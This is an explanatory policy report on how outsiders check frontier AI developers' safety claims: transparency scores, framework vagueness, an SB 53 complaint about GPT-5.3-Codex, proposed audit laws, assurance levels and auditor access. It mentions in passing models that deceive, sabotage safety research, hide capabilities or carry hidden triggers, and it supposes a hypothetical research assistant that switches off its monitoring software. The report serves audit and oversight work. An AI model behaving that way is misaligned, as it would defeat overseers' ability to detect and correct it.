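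Companies have begun to disclose more about their security, but their claims are no easier to check. According to Wan and colleagues, an earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protect model weights. By the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies it covered had described their measures. But an outsider who tested those measures by trying to break in would be committing a crime. The lack of any known theft is also weak evidence that the measures work, because a thief may leave no trace and SB 53 seldom requires a company to report a theft.

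Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial exception. An outsider can train such a model to stop refusing requests and then test its underlying knowledge, which is impossible with a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The history of the training run remains hidden for both kinds of model. A company can also release weights and still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release theirs, and they averaged 30 out of 100 on the index.

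### What companies have published so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of what AI companies publish. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it after release. Two team members scored each company independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could reply with corrections or new disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

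The average score in the 2025 edition was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but IBM has less to lose from it than a frontier developer does. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and Wan and colleagues observe that companies disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

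For accountability, the answers on testing and safeguards are more useful than the totals, which also give credit for things like disclosing water use.

| What the company published about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Names of outside parties hired to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Risk evaluations, completed before release and published with it | 4 |
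| Measured effect of safeguards | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat capability evaluations | 2 |
| Code and prompts to repeat risk evaluations | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risk, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among the companies that did not. Readers can learn little from a name about how the evaluator worked. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

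The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, but the fall is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. The researchers rewrote the test for 2025. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and several became stricter. The mix of companies also changed, and fewer of them wrote their own reports, which tends to lower a score. The 2024 rise was also due in large part to a change of method that let companies count information they first published in their reports to the index. The 2025 edition, the third, was still the current one in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article that also includes a warning about the changed criteria.

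Some of the decline in scores came from companies disclosing less, rather than from the harder test. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, although it is difficult to say how much of either fall came from the harder test.

The companies chose the models for the index in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the results show what companies did when American law left disclosure up to them. The law should lead more of them to publish risk evaluations in time for the next edition, but it gives them no reason to publish code and prompts.

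### How specific the frameworks are

An outsider can also compare a company's conduct with its safety framework, if the framework is specific enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

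One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also helped write the guidelines behind the criteria, and it may be unfair to measure a young industry against nuclear power. The study partly answers the second objection by comparing the companies with each other. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had already made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Companies could copy most of these commitments from each other without any new science.

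Vague wording is the main obstacle for outsiders trying to show that a company broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so nobody can show that a company failed to do what it said. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies also judged risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can too. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its document says.

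Published frameworks let outsiders see when commitments change. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had grown weaker between versions without a clear justification. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no company more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index, and its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). They could do so because the earlier promises were public. But reviewers often can't tell whether a change is a retreat or a sensible correction, since many companies have published revisions without explaining them. SB 53's requirement to justify material changes should help.

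### A complaint built from public documents

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release had violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

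OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI departed from its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, the company had interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, it said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

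The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

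Anyone can read the framework and judge what it requires, and a court could decide that question from the text. It is harder to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which sounds close to the autonomy the company said the model lacked. OpenAI could answer that the model does such work while a person steers it. To judge that answer, an outsider would need the proxy tests, their results and the notes of the experts who reviewed them. The Midas Project also had no direct evidence that the safeguards were missing and inferred this from the public record. An engineer with access to OpenAI's systems could probably have checked this in an afternoon.

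OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the facts met it. It had similarly decided for itself in 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. But the Midas Project could challenge OpenAI only because the company's framework tied specific safeguards to a specific threshold. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider appropriate measures", the group would have had no specific commitment to compare with the company's conduct. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

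### The case for relying on readers

The same episode is a good argument for disclosure. A small group found a possible violation within five days of the release, at no cost to the state. An outside audit would barely have started by then. Regulators need few in-house experts to receive and post a document, and companies already write much of the material for internal use.

Publication also lets many people check the same claim without anyone's permission. A single auditor may be careless or too close to the client. A system card's readers include competitors, journalists, academics and former employees, and only one of them needs to spot a contradiction. AI is making this work easier. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the public record of six companies alongside their own team. The agent found additional material for an average of 13 indicators per company, and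 the team for eight, though experts still had to discard irrelevant results.

Public ranking also seems to lead some companies to disclose more. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and companies released some of the new information on the security of weights in response to the index's requests. But Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers try to avoid a very low rank and have little incentive to earn a high one.

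A public statement can become evidence against the company years after it was made. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls in ChatGPT. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety. Without such promises, a state would have to rely on other legal theories. Families can test parental controls at home, so a false claim about them is much easier to expose than a false claim about how staff use a model internally.

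### What happened when surgeons had to publish

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on what mandatory disclosure does. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that listed each hospital's death rate for heart surgery. Death is a far clearer outcome than anything in a system card, and patients obviously care about it.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) compared elderly heart patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, in the two states with those in the rest of the country. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but they also led doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have worsened their figures. On balance, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among those already very ill. The study covered only the first few years, and it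 does not show that all disclosure backfires. Dranove and Jin treat the result as an example of gaming, in which sellers improve the published number without improving the product.

A developer can game a system card more easily than a surgeon can game a death rate. It can choose question sets on which the model does badly, or focus on the risks that readers look for and neglect the rest. Dranove and Jin mention research suggesting that firms may neglect other aspects of quality when a law covers only one. They also note that death rates are imprecise because deaths are rare, so a hospital's ranking may reflect luck. AI catastrophes on the scale that SB 53 defines are much rarer, and there is no rate to publish, so developers report test scores instead. New York could check a hospital's reported deaths against its medical records, but the records behind a test score stay with the developer.

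## How an independent audit is carried out

An auditor starts with the developer's private records. The United States has not yet had a statutory audit, so the fullest descriptions of the procedure are in a proposal by Brundage and colleagues and in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require two kinds of audit.

### A promise to test a filter

Heron, a large frontier developer, wrote in its safety framework: "We will not deploy a model that crosses our biology threshold until we have tested our misuse filter on it." The filter is separate software that reads users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks any that would help someone make a weapon. Heron released a model above the threshold on May 12. In July, an auditor begins checking whether the company kept its promise.

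The auditor begins with the scope, meaning the promises, models and dates the audit will cover. Heron runs its new model as a public chatbot, as a product for drug companies with a looser filter, and as a research assistant for its own staff. An audit of the chatbot alone could be accurate and still mislead anyone who took it as a verdict on Heron. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and warn that auditors easily end up examining whatever is simplest to inspect instead of what matters most for risk. A good filter on the chatbot, for example, gives no protection if thieves can copy the model's weights and run the model without the filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

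People also disagree about which harms an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues include social harms, such as addiction to AI, while the audits in the FRONTIER Act cover only catastrophic risk. Industry proposals also mostly focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to a paper that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology co-wrote in September 2026, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

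Next, the auditor sets the criteria. Heron's clause leaves open whether "deploy" includes use by its own staff, whether "it" means the exact version that customers received, and how much testing is enough. The auditor has to turn the clause into conditions that can be checked against records. Heron must have tested the version it released, with the filter settings that customers got, and finished the test before the release. The auditor should fix these conditions before anyone looks at the evidence, because otherwise Heron could argue for whichever reading suits the results.

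The auditor then asks for records.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Test log | When the test ran, on which version, and what the filter missed |
| Release log | When customers got access, and to which version |
| Filter settings in the live product | Whether customers got the filter that staff had tested |
| Minutes of the release meeting | Whether managers saw the results before approving the release |
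| Messages between engineers | Whether anyone raised a problem or asked to skip the test |
| List of every test of the filter | Whether Heron left out worse results |

Some of this material is sensitive. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company could require the auditor to read it on the premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies planning a merger already use similar arrangements, in which a small "clean team" reads confidential files and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

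Records can be wrong or incomplete, so the auditor also reruns part of the test and interviews staff. Heron should not be able to watch the rerun, or it could tune the filter to the auditor's questions. In the interviews, the engineer who ran the original test and the manager who approved the release might disagree about what the manager knew. The auditor can also learn that staff do not follow the written release procedure.

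The finding depends on what this work turns up.

| What the auditor learns | Finding |
|---|---|
| Heron tested the released version before release, with the settings customers got | Heron complied |
| Heron finished the test after the release | Heron broke the clause |
| Heron tested an earlier version and then trained the model further | A deviation, whose importance depends on how much the extra training changed |
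| Heron tested in time, and the filter missed 40% of dangerous requests | Heron complied, because the clause requires a test but not a pass |
| Heron's staff used the model for two months before the test | Heron complied, if "deploy" means release to outsiders |
| Staff remember a test, but nobody can find a log | The auditor cannot confirm compliance |
| Heron has the log and refuses to share it | The auditor reports the refusal and may draw an adverse inference |

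Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should assume that the withheld information is unfavorable to the company. The idea comes from established auditing standards. Without such a rule, a company would do better to withhold a damaging record than to hand it over. Under the proposal, the company and the auditor could take a disagreement to arbitration.

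Before the auditor completes the report, Heron can correct factual errors but cannot negotiate the conclusions. Suppose the test log shows that the test finished at 01:40 on May 13, and the release log shows that customers got access at 20:00 on May 12. Heron seems to have released the model almost six hours too early. But the company can show that the test log uses Universal Time, while the release log uses California time, which is seven hours behind. The test therefore ended at 18:40 on May 12 in California, 80 minutes before the release. Heron kept its promise, although the auditor may well ask whether anyone had time to read the results carefully.

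Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. The FRONTIER Act is more specific about compliance audits. The report would have to state whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. It would also have to describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor would have to sign it.

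The finding soon starts to go out of date. If Heron retrains its model in August or loosens the filter to reduce complaints from biologists, the July result no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. They suggest that auditors review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change from day to day.

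Auditors also need to find out what the company did about any problems. The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for the largest developers. If Heron received a critical report on September 1, it would have until September 15 to tell the auditor how it was carrying out the recommended corrections. The auditor would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether Heron's plan was adequate. By October 1, Heron would have to send the government that opinion and a summary of the main findings.

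As introduced, the bill does not itself require Heron to make the corrections, but it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The department could suspend or restrict a model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, outlined revisions that would add one such tool. They would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

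### How to pass with a weak framework

Three outsiders could each examine Heron's filter competently and still give the public very different impressions. An evaluator sends the filter 1,000 dangerous requests and reports that it blocks 600. A compliance auditor reads the logs and reports that Heron tested the filter before the release, as it promised. An adequacy reviewer considers whether a filter that lets through 400 in 1,000 requests is good enough for a model that could help a novice make a weapon, and whether the framework that permitted the release is adequate. If the company's press release says only that Heron "passed an independent audit", readers can't tell that the evaluator and the reviewer would have been alarmed.

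The same conduct can pass or fail a compliance audit depending on how the company worded its promise. In each row below, Heron tests the filter the day before release, learns that it blocks 60% of dangerous requests, and releases the model anyway.

| Clause in the framework | Compliance finding |
|---|---|
| "We will not deploy until the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests in testing" | Heron broke the clause |
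| "We will not deploy until we have tested the filter" | Heron complied |
| "We may test the filter where appropriate" | Heron complied, and would have complied without any test |

Because a compliance audit checks a developer against its own framework, a developer that makes strict commitments can get a worse report than one whose commitments are so vague that they are almost impossible to break. Compliance audits of the loosely worded frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored would probably have been mostly favourable. The law can limit this problem by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain. The FRONTIER Act would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year.

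Compliance audits can still catch a company that skips its own tests or releases a different version from the one it tested, and such failures may be common in a business that ships quickly. They also do not require the auditor to judge how much risk society should accept. Two competent auditors with the same logs should usually agree on whether Heron ran its test in time, while adequacy reviewers could easily disagree about whether the filter was good enough.

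The FRONTIER Act supplies a standard for reviewing adequacy. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but the result can depend on the reviewer's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a reviewer expects Heron's model to bring $20 billion in benefits and fears that it could contribute to an epidemic costing $2 trillion. If the chance of the epidemic is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $2 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $40 billion and it fails. The reviewer could not find out which probability is closer to the truth by testing the filter.

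The same standard would let a developer take more risk with a more useful model. Many people would accept that tradeoff for a cancer drug, but perhaps not for a product that could harm people who never chose to use it. A standard that capped the probability of disaster would avoid the tradeoff, but the reviewer would still have to estimate that probability.

The FRONTIER Act leaves much of this problem to the reviewers, which it calls independent verification organizations. To get a federal licence, an organization would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of it adequate. Arguments about method would at least take place before the reviewer has a client. The bill also gives reviewers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. An organization could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate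 precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and could show that the developer's failure to make them was to blame.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors could reach the same conclusion about Heron with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can distinguish between such audits. A level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusions, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

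| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, seen from outside; some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; logs, decision records, staff in several departments | The areas it samples are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
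| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus inspection of hardware and facilities at short notice | Very little, apart from wholly new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

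Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

At AAL-1, a small team would test Heron's model from outside, with the ability to switch the filter on and off, and would read a limited set of documents about the release. It would notice if the filter missed obvious requests or if a document required by the framework didn't exist. The team would largely accept a manager's statement that staff had tested the filter on May 12. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call work at this level an audit, but they think it is still a meaningful improvement on self-assessment.

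The Heron audit is closer to AAL-2. An auditor at this level relies mainly on direct evidence, reruns some of the company's tests, reads release checklists, and uses statistical signatures to check that customers are using the model it examined. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is almost exactly what the auditor wants to know about Heron. An auditor at this level can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a well-forged log or a model that Heron had never mentioned.

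AAL-3 is for readers who suspect a company of hiding things. The lead auditor would stay for years and review major decisions as managers made them, instead of reconstructing them two months later. The auditor would also track the company's use of computing power, since a large secret training run should use enough to leave a gap in the accounts. Someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Auditors at this level should detect most concealment, but a very sceptical reader would still not rely on their findings when the stakes were very high.

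AAL-4 uses methods from the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Several independently selected teams would work without sharing sources or equipment, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and informants could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. The auditors would assume that a rich and determined company was using every opportunity to cheat, including tampering with the chips.

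Brundage and colleagues think that audits of any frontier developer should reach at least AAL-1, and that the companies with the most advanced models should aim for AAL-2 soon. This second group could be, for example, companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best available. Writing in January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

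These recommendations are sensible for a profession that barely exists, but they mean that near-term audits will mostly rely on the company's good faith. A clean AAL-2 report would be decent evidence that Heron was careful, but much weaker evidence that it was honest. A regulator who suspected fraud would need legal powers to investigate.

### What the rules ask for

Existing laws and proposals use outside assessors for different purposes.

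| Rule | What it asks of outside assessors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit the developer's compliance every year | Begins January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Audit compliance with the developer's own framework every year | Bill in Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Also judge whether its framework and practices are adequate, at least every six months | Bill in Congress |
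| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing of developers; the laws regulate auditors | Signed; the state is still setting them up |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluate models for systemic risk, with exceptions | Applies to companies that signed |
| White House Accord | Serve as external auditor to each signatory | Voluntary |

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire the auditor themselves, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill also sets requirements for access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

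In Illinois, the duty to have a framework and the duty to have it audited start on the same day, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would find little history under the Illinois law. Most large developers, though, will have been following a framework in California for two years by then. The audit should also matter outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' similar laws as a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. Broadband Breakfast noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the negotiations over the Illinois bill. Their involvement probably made the law easier to pass, and it may also help explain why the audit covers compliance but not adequacy.

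The FRONTIER Act would cover a different set of companies from the Illinois law, which applies a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The federal test uses both revenue and AI development costs over the past 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in costs, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in costs. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on a frontier model would need a federal compliance audit but not an Illinois one. The federal test seems better, because a developer can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

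Very large developers would need both kinds of audit. The adequacy review would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The reviewer would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the reviewer would have seven days to issue a supplement. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

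Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred it to two committees. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill has not passed when a new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau and colleagues reported. Rebecca Kern, a technology policy reporter, told Broadband Breakfast that the party could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting the current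 version's concessions.

One of those concessions is the clause that would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the Illinois law among the clause's targets, along with California's and New York's. A state could argue that a duty it enacted before the federal law isn't "new", but the summary would be evidence against that argument.

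The timing could also leave a gap in required audits. The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but developers would have at least a year after that before they had to hire a federal compliance auditor. If Congress passed the original text in June 2027, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place, and no developer would need a federal audit before June 2028. Trahan's revised outline would avoid this gap because it spares state laws that are more protective.

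California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would be less exposed to the federal ban because they place no duties on developers. They could still affect audits that another state requires. Under AB 1405, a San Francisco developer that hires an auditor to meet Illinois's requirement may need to choose a firm that California has registered. Auditors could also use the standards written under SB 813 for audits in both states.

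Governor Newsom convened a group of AI experts through Executive Order N-9-26. The group appears to be the four-person panel whose recommendations he released on November 18. The panel's call for mandatory testing goes well beyond the two laws.

The European Code of Practice requires companies that signed its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked for an evaluator early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but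 it gives companies little reason to help increase their number.

The Code also requires signatories to check, at least once a year, both whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have complied with them. But the companies carry out these checks themselves, so no outsider has to look at Heron's log.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Participation is voluntary and nobody can enforce the Accord in court, but a company that falsely claimed to be following it could face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

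## What an auditor can verify with a given level of access

A company can give an outside auditor anything from a login for its public chatbot to full use of the model's weights and interviews with its engineers. The claims the auditor can check depend on which of these the company grants.

### Kinds of access

A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through many layers of calculation, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights govern this calculation, and its intermediate results are called activations. An auditor might have access to the text, the probabilities, the activations or the weights, and might also be able to examine records and talk to people.

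| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it makes checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's answers to the auditor's own prompts | "Without its safeguards, the model answers fewer than 20% of our virology questions correctly" |
| Probabilities | How likely the model was to produce each possible token | "The model picks the dangerous option less than once in 10,000 tries" |
| Activations | The intermediate results behind an answer | "The model takes no account of a user's politics" |
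| Weights | A working copy that the auditor can train further | "We removed this knowledge, and did not just teach the model to refuse" |
| Training data | The text the model learned from | "We left papers on making viruses more dangerous out of the training data" |
| Logs | Records of tests, releases, use and computing power | "Training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations" |
| Staff | Interviews, and the chance to watch people work | "The safety team can delay a release" |

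Access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can save an auditor a lot of testing. Suppose an auditor asks a multiple-choice question about a pathogen 100 times and the model never picks the right answer. The auditor can't tell whether the model would pick it once in 200 tries or never. With the probabilities, a single query might show that the right answer has a 0.5% chance of being picked.

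*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives an example of how access to activations can help an auditor. A language model might pander to users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who sees only the answers has to look for a pattern across many conversations. With the activations, the auditor can train a small program to guess from them whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no such program does better than chance, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to those views.

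An auditor with the weights can train a copy of the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If dangerous knowledge returns after a little training on unrelated material, the developer had hidden it rather than removed it. The auditor has to keep the answers out of the training material, or the test would only show that the model can learn them.

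Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor with access to logs and staff compare the computing power a company declares with the amount its records show, follow a procedure through the company from start to finish, and have managers sign statements about what they did. A signed statement proves little on its own but gives the auditor a specific claim to test against the records.

Researchers call access to a model's outputs alone "black-box", access to everything inside the model "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box". Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Access to the model and outside-the-box access provide different evidence, so neither can replace the other. An auditor can't learn from the weights whether managers read the test results before a release, or from the minutes of their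 meeting what information about viruses the model can provide.

The labels for access levels are also inconsistent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count further training on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Readers of a report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell whether the auditor could train the model further. Similarly, the European Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't list what that includes. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make this clearer. Outputs and basic information might be enough for a minor update, partial access to the internals would suit a large jump in capability, and full access would be for models that could do something quite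 new.

Access is also less useful if the auditor has little time to use it. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the company may keep changing the model and then release a version that differs from the one the evaluators tested.

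Companies resist deep access mainly because weights and trade secrets could leak. Even a model's output probabilities can reveal details of its design, such as the size of its layers. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. An auditor could run tests on the company's servers through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop the tests on a mock version of the model and submit them for the company to run on the real one. They also point out that AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, so a company's own employees may be a bigger source of leaks than its auditors.

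### The argument that outputs are not enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the known outside audits of leading models had relied mostly on outputs. Their main objection to this was that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only an unusual input sets off, such as misbehavior tied to a hidden trigger planted during training. An auditor with white-box access can search far more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would bring the model closest to a failure.

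An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can't study its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked it. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

Some of this evidence applies less well to language models. Many of the efficient search methods came from image recognition, where a program can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount, and they are harder to apply to text. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect, and that some methods using only outputs are competitive with white-box methods on language models. Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and would benefit from deeper access. Developers have interests too. In 2021, while lobbying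 on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that audits must at least test a system's outputs. These tests give concrete evidence about the system being audited, are easy to repeat, and use the same methods whatever the system's internal design. This is compatible with the argument for deeper access, since a minimum may not be enough. They also say the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

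### How much a clean run of tests is worth

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the research assistant at Heron, the imaginary developer, switches off the software that monitors it. Call the share of tasks in which this happens r. A single task passes without it with probability 1 − r, and n independent tasks all pass without it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that the auditor sees the behaviour at least once is therefore:

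1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 tasks | In 1,000 tasks | In 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An auditor who runs 1,000 tasks would almost certainly notice a behaviour that occurs once in 100 tasks, but would have about a 10% chance of noticing one that occurs once in 10,000.

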